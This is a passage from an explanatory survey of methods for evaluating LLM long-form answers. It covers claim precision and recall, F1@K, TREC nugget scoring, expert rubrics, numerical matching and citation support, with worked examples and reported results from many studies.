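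A summary can also mislead by presenting true events in the wrong order. In an example from *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025), Mike is violent toward Amy, and she later goes out with John. If a summary mentions the outing first, it seems to have caused the violence. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write misleading versions of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes by reordering events in this way. They then measured how often each metric scored the correct summary above a misleading one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

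FActScore scored 50.5%, so it could not tell misleading summaries from accurate ones. ROUGE-L scored 54.1%, and the best result, 64.2%, came from GPT-4o mini reading each summary as a whole. Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which also checks whether events are in the right order, and report that it beats existing claim-based methods by over 8%. The best of those methods scored only 56.6%, so DoveScore probably still misses many misleading summaries.

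Neither repair deals with false reasoning in general. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so a splitter that separates them would remove the only error, the false link between them. This is a serious weakness for grading explanations, where the main point is often how one fact leads to another.

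### When the source is silent or wrong

An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. Individual sentences in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another 7 were missing from articles that would probably have mentioned them if they were true, and 5 were subjective. The annotators had made mistakes on 3 claims, one claim was irrelevant, and for the last one Wikipedia was inconsistent and partly wrong.

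Even a search of the whole web leaves many claims undecided. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against Google results, the results supported 176 (55%) and contradicted 9. The other 135 were undecided, usually because no result mentioned some part of the claim or the connection between its parts. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported.

Song and colleagues merged contradicted and undecided claims into one category because the search results contradicted so few claims. The two could be reported separately, but when the team tried this in 2024, language models did worse at choosing among three labels (supported, contradicted and undecided) than between two. Stronger models may now do better.

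The choice of source can greatly affect measured accuracy. The doctors' original replies supported 93% of the claims MedScore extracted from the medical answers, while the medical literature supported 63%. The answers were rewritten versions of those replies, so the higher figure mainly shows that the rewriting was faithful. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues found that the literature search often failed to retrieve a relevant passage for a true claim, so the lower figure partly reflects missing evidence.

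For questions that an encyclopedia covers well, the choice of source matters less. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure to save money. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. A fixed source can also suit the purpose better. *HalluLens* uses one to test whether models stray from their training data, while search results are better for testing current facts.

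### Facts that models get right only in short answers

Testing a model's knowledge with short questions takes less work than checking the claims in long answers. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested whether results on short questions carry over to long answers. They wrote five short questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, 3,000 in all, and combined each set of five into one long question. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both kinds. A language model checked the answers against the correct ones, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 92% of the short answers and 95% of the long ones.

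Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately than in one long answer. For 73% to 78% of the facts, a model was either right in both the short and long answers or wrong in both, and it was more often wrong in both. Models got most of the remaining facts right in the short answer but wrong in the long one.

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Min and colleagues had found that claims near the end of a biography are less accurate than those near the beginning, but the models in that study chose what to write and may have started with the best-known facts. Here the questions fixed the order, so the result is stronger evidence that long answers cause errors, unless the later questions were harder.

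Errors also came in runs. After four correct facts, the next one was correct 57% of the time, and after three wrong ones, only 24%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, in which one error leads to another. But half of their topics were popular and half obscure, so a model that got four facts right was probably just more accurate on that topic throughout.

These results mean that a score on short questions cannot replace checking the claims in long answers. They also mean that a model that writes longer answers may have lower claim precision even if it has learned just as much, because more of its claims come late in the answer.

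### When claim precision can rank models

Claim-based measures can separate models much more widely than ROUGE-L does. On 50 ELI5 questions, the VeriScore results that Song and colleagues reported for 16 models ranged from 29 for Gemma 2B to 72 for GPT-4o. Some of that range comes from answer length, since VeriScore combines precision with the number of supported claims.

A ranking by claim precision is fair only if all the models answer the same questions and every answer is scored with the same splitter, source and checker. Changing the splitter alone can move a score by 5 points, so a small lead is weak evidence unless it also appears with a second splitter. Min and colleagues similarly advise running two versions of the automatic checker and reporting how well the two versions agree.

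The models should also write similar amounts. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both had a FActScore of about 40%, but Vicuna's biographies contained 46 claims on average and Alpaca's only 17. Vicuna 13B declined to answer 23% of the prompts, which don't count toward its score. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the share of declined prompts and the average number of claims next to the score.

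Model rankings on one kind of question may not hold for another. In Song and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o came first on five of six tasks, including biographies and ELI5. On the sixth, a collection of requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, Mistral 7B came first and GPT-4o ranked below several other models. Developers should therefore test models on the kind of question they expect from users.

The ranking still depends on the quality of the source and the claims. If the source covers little of the subject, a model that sticks to well-documented facts will rank above one that gives correct but less common information. A person can check for this by reading a sample of the unsupported claims and counting how many are false. They should also read some of the answers in full, because a checker that assesses each claim separately will miss a false causal link between claims.

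## How is completeness measured?

If a model is asked how jellyfish function without brains and replies "Jellyfish live in water", its claim precision is 100% because the statement is true, even though it does not answer the question. To measure what an answer leaves out, researchers first have to decide what it should contain. They do this by setting a target number of facts, listing the facts an answer needs, or having experts write a rubric, a marking scheme for a particular question.

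### A target number of facts

The claim checker SAFE came with a score called F1@K, which Song and colleagues later adopted for VeriScore. It combines claim precision with a simple substitute for recall. If an answer makes C claims, the source supports S of them, and a full answer should have K supported claims, then

precision P = S / C

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. Once an answer has K supported claims, its recall is 1, and more claims cannot raise it. The target K is only a count of claims because, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, nobody can list every fact that an open-ended answer might need.

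The choice of K can decide which of two answers wins. Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, all of them supported, and a long answer makes 40 claims, 30 of them supported:

| K | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 21 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The short answer scores higher for any K up to 13, and the long one scores higher from 14 upward. Song and colleagues set K for each kind of question to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, which gave 11 for requests that people had sent to ChatGPT and 21 for ELI5. K therefore reflects how much those models usually write, not how much a reader needs, and adding several wordy models to the test would raise it.

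GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 wrote 16 sentences per answer on average and scored 62.9 on ELI5, while the later version 1106 wrote fewer than 9 and scored 42.8. Song and colleagues attribute the later version's low scores to its shorter answers, but they doubt that longer answers are always better.

F1@K also treats all supported claims alike. An answer with 21 facts about where jellyfish live would get full recall on the question about their nervous systems. The score measures how much supported information an answer contains, not how complete it is.

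### Required facts from a reference answer

Claim recall is the share of required facts that an answer states, so it needs a list of those facts. The easiest way to get one is to split a reference answer into claims. The net-margin reference from earlier gives three: the margin was 12% before, it rose in 2024, and it reached 15%. Answer B ("Profitability improved by three percentage points, reaching 15%") states the last two, if the year comes from the question. The 12% follows by subtraction, so B's claim recall is 3/3 if the checker counts inferred claims and 2/3 otherwise.

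Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, break this matching into steps. For a set F of reference facts and a set G of facts from the answer,

claim recall = (number of facts in F that one or more facts in G entail) / (number of facts in F)

Their program first splits the reference and the answer into facts of similar size. For each reference fact, it looks for facts in the answer with similar wording and uses a language model to check whether any of them, alone or together, entail the reference fact. If not, it searches again by comparing embeddings and repeats the check. A reference fact that fails both checks counts as missing.

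In one of their examples, the question is which European directors influenced the continent's cinema between 1930 and 1970. The reference includes Federico Fellini and his film *8½*, while the answer credits "Eight and a Half" to "Il Maestro", Fellini's nickname. Word matching misses that these are the same director and film. It can also wrongly match the answer's "Bergman Jr." to Ingmar Bergman.

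Ardestani and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. QAMPARI and RoMQA ask for lists of things, while ExpertQA has answers in paragraphs to questions from experts in 32 fields. The F1 scores below show how well each method identified which reference facts the answers covered:

| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, all facts in one prompt | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
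| LongRecall with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall with Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The same Gemini model did much better when it checked a few candidates at a time. With all the facts in one prompt, it often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to something in the answer. But even LongRecall did poorly on ExpertQA, the dataset most like ordinary long-form answers.

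The correct labels in this test came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the evidence of agreement with people is indirect. The researchers themselves labeled 80 pairs of facts from each of two datasets. Llama's agreement with their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.87 on one dataset and 0.82 on the other, about as high as the researchers' agreement with each other.

### Finding out where the facts went missing

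*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to retrieval-based systems. Its "recall" is the share of reference claims that the answer states. Its confusingly named "claim recall" is the share that the retrieved passages contain, so it measures the search rather than the answer.

Comparing the share of reference claims in the retrieved passages with the share in the answer helps a developer find the cause of an omission. In tests on 4,162 questions, the best system combined GPT-4 with a retriever called E5-Mistral. On average, the retrieved passages contained 83.5% of the reference claims, but the answers stated only 53.0%. The retriever missed 16.5% of the claims, and GPT-4 left out at least another 30% that were in the passages. A better retriever alone would therefore fix only a minority of the omissions.

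To compare their measures with human judgments, Ru and colleagues showed annotators 280 pairs of answers from eight systems and asked which answer in each pair was more complete, and by how much. They then correlated the annotators' preferences with the differences in each metric's scores. Pearson correlation uses the size of the differences, and Spearman correlation uses only their order.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
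|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Embedding similarity (from the RAGAS toolkit) | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| RAGChecker recall | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| A second annotator | 0.72 | 0.68 |

RAGChecker's recall clearly beat ROUGE-L and BERTScore on completeness. Its advantage over embedding similarity is less certain, because which of the two ranks higher depends on the correlation measure.

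Some of RAGChecker's errors come from splitting the text into claims. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) compared the claims RAGChecker extracted from the findings of AI research agents with those a person extracted. The precision was 0.95 and the recall 0.86, so RAGChecker missed about one claim in seven.

Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, also found that RAGChecker's recall correlated very strongly with human scores, on 96 questions about a telecommunications business. But he warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because all the answers came from one system. RAGChecker's measure of the retrieved passages correlated at nearly 0.7 with the human scores for the answers, even though it doesn't use the answers. This is plausibly because easy questions tend to have both good passages and good answers. A measure of how easy a question is would also correlate with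 human scores, but it would give every system the same result. Ru and colleagues' test avoids this problem by comparing two answers to the same question.

### Facts pooled from many documents

A list can also draw on many documents instead of one reference answer. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, has used such lists since 2003. Its assessors call each fact on the list a "nugget" and mark it "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but optional.

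Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the method for TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, where systems had to answer 301 search queries in up to 400 words each. GPT-4o read the relevant passages for a query and built up a list of up to 30 nuggets, adding to it and revising it as it went. It then labeled each nugget as vital or okay, and the program kept the 20 most important. To score an answer, GPT-4o decided whether the answer supported each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is strict:

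vital score = (vital nuggets that the answer fully supports) / (all vital nuggets)

For the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", these are five of the nuggets and GPT-4o's verdicts on one answer:

| Nugget | Importance | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Full |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | None |
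| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partial |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Full |
| The trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | Partial |

On these five alone, the vital score is 2/4. A score over all nuggets would be 2/5.

NIST's assessors produced lists for 56 of the queries and matched them to the answers by hand. They edited automatic drafts for 36 queries, which took about an hour each, and wrote the lists from scratch for the other 20, which took about two and a half hours each. Pradeep and colleagues then compared the human and automatic rankings of 45 submissions using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89 with the edited lists, so about 94% of the pairs were in the same order, and 0.73 with the lists written from scratch, or about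 86%.

Agreement was much weaker within single queries, where tau averaged only 0.49 across the 36 queries with edited lists. The average rose to 0.66 when GPT-4o did the matching with the assessors' lists. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic score can rank systems but is not good enough for finding faults in individual answers.

An automatic score also doesn't show what share of the facts a person would find in the answers. GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the assessors in 2024, but a year later GPT-4.1 was more lenient. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports human and automatic scores for 20 submissions, based on the same lists of facts for 22 queries. GPT-4.1's vital scores were 3 to 16 points out of 100 higher than the assessors' for every submission. The ranking changed less, with the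 two best submissions trading places. By the assessors' count, even the best submission stated only 39% of the vital facts.

As with F1@K, a longer answer has more chances to include a required fact. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) advises weighing the vital score against answer length, though it also found large differences between submissions with equally long answers. TREC limits this advantage by capping answers at 400 words.

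### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric can include requirements that are not facts, such as asking a patient about symptoms or explaining why two studies disagree. Each criterion usually has a weight. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and write reports, a language model marks each criterion as passed or failed and accepts equivalent wording where the rubric allows it. The score for a report is

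score = (total weight of the criteria passed) / (total weight of all criteria)

ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, uses the same formula. According to *Autorubric* (2026), experienced researchers wrote its 931 criteria and weighted each from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). If a question has three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that misses only the core finding scores 3/6, compared with 2/3 if the criteria were unweighted.

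HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies physicians' rubrics to thousands of medical conversations. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion is worth positive or negative points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI Overviews in Google's search results, with a median of 12 criteria each. About 70% of the criteria described content the answer should include, and the rest described content it should avoid. A HealthBench score therefore reflects errors as well as omissions.

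The same study checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against 6,200 grades by physicians and got a macro-F1 of 0.707, close to the 0.709 that HealthBench had reported. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so it penalizes a grader that favors the more common verdict. If 80% of the criteria were met, a grader that always answered "met" would be right 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

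With a macro-F1 of 0.71, GPT-4.1 still disagrees with the physicians on many individual criteria. The physicians' grades cover only 34 general criteria that many conversations share, so the check does not show how well GPT-4.1 grades criteria specific to one conversation, which made up 85% of the criteria in the AI Overviews study.

Rubrics for research reports are often longer. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes the ResearchRubrics benchmark, which has 2,593 expert-written criteria for 101 prompts, about 26 per prompt. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a rubric benchmark for professional research reports, compared its scores with experts' assessments of 72 reports by six AI agents. The Spearman correlations for its three dimensions of quality were between 0.78 and 0.83.

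*DRBench Pro* also tested whether judges should give partial credit. All three of its LLM judges agreed better with human-reviewed labels when they had only two verdicts, covered or not covered, than when they had a third for partial credit. Disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors at TREC also often involved partial support.

Experts disagree about criteria too. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), financial analysts with about ten years' experience agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.62, and LLM judges agreed with the analysts at 0.69. The benchmark keeps only criteria on which three LLM judges reach the same verdict. This makes the scores more consistent but may remove some of the most useful criteria. On ResearcherBench, *Autorubric* found that judges disagreed on 28% of criteria about critical analysis, but only 14% to 15% of criteria about depth or listing things.

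### Does a fixed list bring back the problem of the single reference?

A list of claims taken from one reference answer allows for different wording but not for different content. If the reference is about a jellyfish's nerve cells, an answer about how little the jellyfish needs to decide would have a claim recall of zero. Rubrics can have the same weakness. DeepResearch Bench II, which *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* also describes, has 9,430 criteria based on expert-written articles. Experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria, which still started from what the articles' writers chose to include.

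RAGChecker's precision can penalize an answer for making additional points, because it counts any claim that the reference does not support as incorrect. For the best system Ru and colleagues tested, 38% of the claims were incorrect by this definition, but the retrieved passages supported about 85% of those claims. Ru and colleagues treat these supported claims as noise that the model copied from the passages. Some probably were irrelevant or wrong, but others may have been true and useful, and the researchers did not check how many.

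People seem to be more flexible than LLM judges about extra or different content. In one case from Ardestani and colleagues' study, the reference was about investment inflows and job creation, while the answer discussed broader effects such as lost market access and economic uncertainty. The human annotators accepted it as a match, but the LLM judges did not. In most of the study's disagreements, people accepted a match that the LLM judges rejected.

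Pooling facts from many documents makes the list depend less on one writer's choices. The TREC results suggest that this works for comparing systems, since the submissions ranked in mostly the same order when the list changed. But part of that agreement came from the assessors starting with automatic drafts. On 20 queries, tau was 0.83 with edited drafts and 0.73 with lists written from scratch, though the two sets of queries differed, which may also have contributed to the gap. The exact list matters much more for a single query, as the drop in average tau from 0.66 to 0.49 shows.

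Another remedy is to count only essential facts, so that an answer is not penalized for leaving out optional ones. Automatic scores agreed slightly less with human scores when only vital nuggets were counted than when all nuggets were, with a tau of 0.89 against 0.90 for edited lists and 0.73 against 0.76 for lists written from scratch. It is also difficult to decide which facts are essential. The assessors marked about 60% of their nuggets as vital, while GPT-4o marked 66% to 70% of its own for the same queries. These correlations only compare automatic scores with human scores of the same type, so they do not show whether vital nuggets are a better measure of quality.

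In 2025, TREC also tried a more lenient score. Upadhyay and colleagues divided each query into parts, such as athletes' pay and the cultural influence of sports, and counted a part as covered if the answer fully supported at least one of that part's nuggets. Two answers can then give different facts about athletes' pay and both get credit. The submission that stated 39% of the vital facts covered 70% of the parts. But a good point still gets no credit if it appears in none of the documents used to make the list.

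## How are the numbers in an answer checked?

Many of the facts a financial or medical answer needs are numbers. A program can compare two numbers without deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, so matching numbers is simpler and takes less computation than checking whole claims.

### Comparing two sets of numbers

Long and colleagues use numerical matching to score the answers in FinLFQA. Their program extracts all the numbers in the reference answer, which form the set G, and all the numbers in the model's answer, which form the set M. M ∩ G is the set of numbers that match, and the vertical bars stand for the size of a set:

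precision = |M ∩ G| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ G| / |G|

F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two.

The program allows for different ways of writing the same number. A number matches if it is within 1% of the reference, so 3.965 matches 3.97. The program also treats "3 million", "3,000 thousands" and "3,000,000" as equal, and it applies scale factors of 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 and their inverses. The factor of 100 presumably lets 0.15 match 15%.

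In the net-margin example, the reference is "Net margin rose from 12% to 15% in 2024", so G contains 12, 15 and 2024. Answer C is new:

| Answer | Numbers found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Net margin rose from 12% to 51% in 2024" | 12, 51, 2024 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| B: "Profitability improved by three percentage points, reaching 15%" | 15 | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| B, if the program reads "three" as a number | 3, 15 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 |
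| C: "Net margin fell from 15% to 12% in 2024" | 15, 12, 2024 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |

A scores higher than B, even though A is wrong and B is correct, because A gets credit for repeating the year. If the program ignored years, A would score 0.50 and B 0.67.

C reverses the facts and still gets a perfect score, because a set of numbers doesn't show what each number describes. This is a serious weakness for FinLFQA, where every question concerns two companies and an answer that swaps their margins would also score 1.

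### Why correct figures can lower precision

On the development questions, GPT-4o's post-hoc answers contained on average 58.0% of the reference's numbers (recall), but only 37.9% of the answers' own numbers were in the reference (precision). Recall was higher than precision for all eight models in all three settings.

Some of the other 62% may be correct numbers that the reference leaves out. One model answer in the paper compares two companies' current ratios (current assets divided by current liabilities). It gives the assets and liabilities of both companies, and then the ratios, 2.32 and 0.96. If a reference contained only the two ratios, the four correct inputs would count as errors, even though a reader needs them to check the ratios. Precision would be 2/6 and F1 would be 0.5, before counting any dates.

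The LLM judge gave GPT-4o's post-hoc answers an average of 4.4 out of 5 for numerical correctness, which would be unlikely if most of their numbers were wrong. GPT-4o was grading its own answers, but its numerical correctness scores on a sample of 50 answers correlated at 0.81 with those of people with finance backgrounds. Many of the unmatched numbers were therefore probably correct, although Long and colleagues do not report how many.

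### What the tolerance and scale rules let through

A 1% tolerance lets any year from 2004 to 2044 match 2024, because 1% of 2024 is about 20. The paper describes no separate rule for years.

The tolerance can also hide small calculation errors. Long and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4o's answers and classed 20% of the errors they found as numbers that the model extracted or calculated incorrectly. Their example is an answer that gives a share of assets as 82%, when the model's own code returned 81.4%. Their metric would count this as a match, because 82 is within 0.7% of 81.4.

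The scale factors could hide much larger errors. If the program tries every factor on every number, as the description suggests, "$3 thousand" matches "$3 million" and 0.15% matches 15%. Yet the error analysis lists mismatched units among the model's mistakes, such as when only a table's header gives the unit.

A safer method is to read the unit next to each number, convert both numbers to the same unit and compare them once. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) does this for calculations in medical physics, such as radiation doses. Its grading program accepted the correct value in all 7,334 tests that gave it in an equivalent unit and rejected it in all 8,234 that gave it in an incompatible one. These tests used answers in a fixed format, though, and the right unit is harder to find in a paragraph.

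Nusrat also set a separate tolerance for each kind of calculation. He randomly changed the inputs by up to 0.05%, about as much as rounding might, and measured how much the answer changed. He then chose the smallest of five standard tolerances that covered nearly all of this change plus the rounding of the answer itself. The final tolerances were between 0.5% and 2%.

Even so, a grader that accepts any answer within a tolerance can't catch errors smaller than that tolerance. Nusrat simulated 97 kinds of mistake at different levels of difficulty. When a mistake typically changed the result by at least twice the tolerance, the grader rejected 71% to 100% of the wrong answers. When the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, it rejected at most 48%. It never rejected an answer for leaving out either of two small correction factors that the protocol for calibrating a treatment beam requires.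 In some calibrations, GPT-6 Luna also made two errors that canceled each other out, so the final number passed.

### When the reference is wrong

A strict tolerance helps little if the reference number is wrong or the question is ambiguous. In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang et al. (2025) rechecked four sets of financial calculation problems. They corrected 7% to 13% of the answers in each set and clarified other questions, such as one where "the range" could mean either two numbers or the difference between them. They also specified the units, signs and decimal places, and reduced the tolerance to 0.2%. Earlier graders had allowed errors of 1% or ignored units and signs.

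On the CodeFinQA set, these changes raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 61.8% to 85.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 60.9% to 87.4%, putting R1 ahead of V3. A smaller tolerance can only lower a score, so the rise must come from the other changes. Tang and colleagues revised only 14% of the questions in this set, so clearer instructions about the format probably explain much of the rise.

As models improve, bad references cause a larger share of the mismatches. In Nusrat's test, the grader rejected only nine answers from the four best models. Four of those nine followed the official report on radiation shielding on points that the benchmark had misstated or left open.

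### Matching a number with what it describes

To catch an answer like C, a program has to compare each number together with its company, measure and period. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) represents each financial fact as four parts: entity, metric, value and time. If any part is missing, the fact is invalid. The net-margin reference then contains two facts:

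- (the company, net margin, 12%, 2023)
- (the company, net margin, 15%, 2024)

Answer C gets both facts wrong, so its F1 falls from 1 to 0. Answer A gets one of the two right, for an F1 of 0.5. Answer B gets credit for the second fact if the program takes the year from the question and matches "profitability" to net margin. Its F1 is then 0.67 if the program also excludes the three-point improvement as a calculated figure.

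Other benchmarks use the same all-or-nothing rule. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026) counts a financial fact as correct only if every attribute is correct. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) also requires each scientific finding to be credited to the right paper.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that splits financial answers into claims, extracts the value, unit, period and entity from each numerical claim, and looks for the same combination in the company's tables. The difficulty is extracting these parts correctly. The system's F1 for detecting false claims was 88.1% for numerical claims, the lowest of six claim types, compared with 95.6% for claims about a company's attributes. The system found only 71.4% of the errors when the false value was within 5% of the true one.

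The system also rejected some correct claims. About half of these false alarms involved words such as "approximately", and nearly a third involved figures that a company had later restated. Differences in format can also cause false alarms. When checked against human labels, the number detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) wrongly flagged 13% of the outputs that contained no invented number. Six of its seven false alarms were outputs that copied a correct figure in a form such as "$X million".

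### Running the calculation

Table lookup cannot check a calculated figure that does not appear in the source. Guo and colleagues' system checks these figures by choosing one of 47 formula templates, retrieving the inputs from the tables and recalculating the result, with a tolerance of 0.5%. Its F1 on these claims was 90.2%. They report that detectors that treat all claims alike miss 43% of errors in calculated figures.

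FinLFQA instead requires the model to supply its own Python code, and measures the share of code snippets that run without errors. For GPT-4o, the share was 9.3% when it wrote the code after the answer, 26.3% when it wrote both together, and 29.8% when it could also run the code and revise it. Among 50 failures that Long and colleagues examined, 46% called a function without the inputs it needed, 20% calculated a result but did not return it, and 16% had faulty indentation. These programming errors provide little information about whether the model chose the right calculation.

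A successful run also doesn't mean that the result is correct. Code that divides net income by total assets and labels the result "net margin" runs without an error. In the post-hoc setting, 14.3% of Llama 3.2 3B's code ran, compared with 9.3% of GPT-4o's. Yet Llama's numerical F1 was lower, at 25.3 compared with 42.3 for GPT-4o.

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), a language model generated a tool to convert a dose of one steroid into the equivalent dose of another. The tool used the wrong conversion factor and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Of the system's 146 errors, 66 came from generated tools and 80 from misreading patient notes. Checking only the code would miss those 80 errors, because correct code gives a wrong result when its inputs are wrong.

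A full check therefore covers the formula, the inputs and the arithmetic. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade each of these on 940 medical calculations. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.7% under the original rule, which accepted any final answer within 5% of the correct one, and 43.6% when every step had to be right. Part of the drop may come from a stricter rounding rule they also introduced. On a sample of 46 questions, the grader agreed with experts more often than non-experts did.

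### Checking numbers with a language model

A language model can check each numerical claim against the source, as in measures of claim precision, but it can be unreliable when only a number changes. *NumPert* (2025) altered the numbers in claims and evidence and found that all the models it tested were highly vulnerable, especially when it masked numbers or made them negative. Including a few altered examples in the prompt helped the models regain accuracy. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that training on altered claims substantially reduces this vulnerability.

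The task is easier if the judge also sees the correct number. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 verdicts from each of three judges on school mathematics problems:

| Judge | False positive rate (accepting a wrong answer) | False negative rate (rejecting a correct answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |

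All the errors involved units. The judges are old models, and newer ones may do better. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.2 explicit rules for units and signs and had it judge answers to questions about single financial figures. They reviewed 524 answers it had rejected and found that only 13 (2.5%) were correct. They did not estimate how many wrong answers it had accepted, which may be the more common error. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges on mathematics and general reasoning, 60% to 65% of the top three judges' errors were wrong answers they had accepted.

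Fixed rules tend to reject correct answers. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash marked correct, while a trained model accepted 78.7%. Gemini may have been wrong about some of these answers. The rules did worst on lists and free text, so the gap is probably smaller for plain numbers.

False alarms become a major problem when there is no reference number to check against. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models could tell if companies' financial statements were internally consistent. In nine of 14 runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the statements that contained no error. One run found every error with no false alarms, but it found only 79% of the errors when Panda rounded the figures, as companies do in real statements.

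Nusrat also had models check a colleague's calculations, half of which contained an error. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the result, it flagged 99% of the wrong ones and 4% of the correct ones. If only 1% of calculations were wrong, these rates would mean that among 10,000 calculations, it would flag 99 of the 100 wrong ones and 396 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only one in five flagged calculations would be wrong. Weaker models raised fewer false alarms when they could see the working. For example, gpt-oss-20b flagged 39% of correct calculations when it saw only the result, but only 5% when it saw all the steps. It also caught fewer errors when it saw the steps, 82% instead of 96%.

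### When plain matching is enough

Plain matching works well if the question determines what the number describes. Kim and Huang give the example "What was Apple's Q3 2024 revenue?", which names the company, the measure and the period. The program then only has to compare one value in a known unit, and it needs a language model only if the answer's format makes the value hard to find. The program should require an exact match for years, and a person should read a sample of the mismatches to look for wrong reference answers.

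Numerical F1 can give a rough ranking of models on long answers. In FinLFQA, it agreed with the judge's ranking much better than ROUGE-L or BERTScore did. A model can lose its lead by explaining how it reached its figures, so developers should report recall separately and instruct all the models to show the same amount of working. If an answer compares several companies or years, the program must also match each number's company and period for its score to be reliable.

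## How is the evidence behind an answer checked?

Many systems cite passages so that readers can check their statements. Researchers measure whether these citations are right in two ways, both often called "citation precision". One method compares the cited passages with those that annotators chose for the same question. The other checks whether the cited passages support the statement.

FinLFQA and LongEval use the first method. For each LongEval question, the organizers supplied ten documents and labeled some of them relevant. If C is the set of documents an answer cites and R is the set of relevant ones,

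evidence precision = |C ∩ R| / |C|

According to *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, the final score is the average over all questions. FinLFQA does the same with paragraphs from company reports, and adds evidence recall, |C ∩ R| / |R|. These scores are easy to compute, but they don't depend on what the answer says, so an answer that cites the right paragraph but misrepresents it still gets full credit.

### How ALCE checks support

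*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, an early benchmark for the second method. In ALCE, each sentence of an answer counts as a statement and may cite up to three passages of 100 words. An entailment model then judges whether the cited passages make the statement true.

Citation recall is the share of statements that are supported, meaning that their cited passages together entail them. A statement without citations counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that belong to a supported statement and are not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the statement but the other cited passages together do.

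Suppose a question asks how and why a company's net margin changed in 2024. The annotators chose paragraph 4 of its annual report, which gives the margins for both years, and paragraph 9, which explains that higher prices caused the rise. An answer makes two statements with three citations:

| Statement | Cited paragraph | Content of the paragraph | Chosen by annotators? | Supports the statement? |
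|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net margin rose from 12% to 15% in 2024 | 2 | Both margins, in a letter to shareholders | No | Yes |
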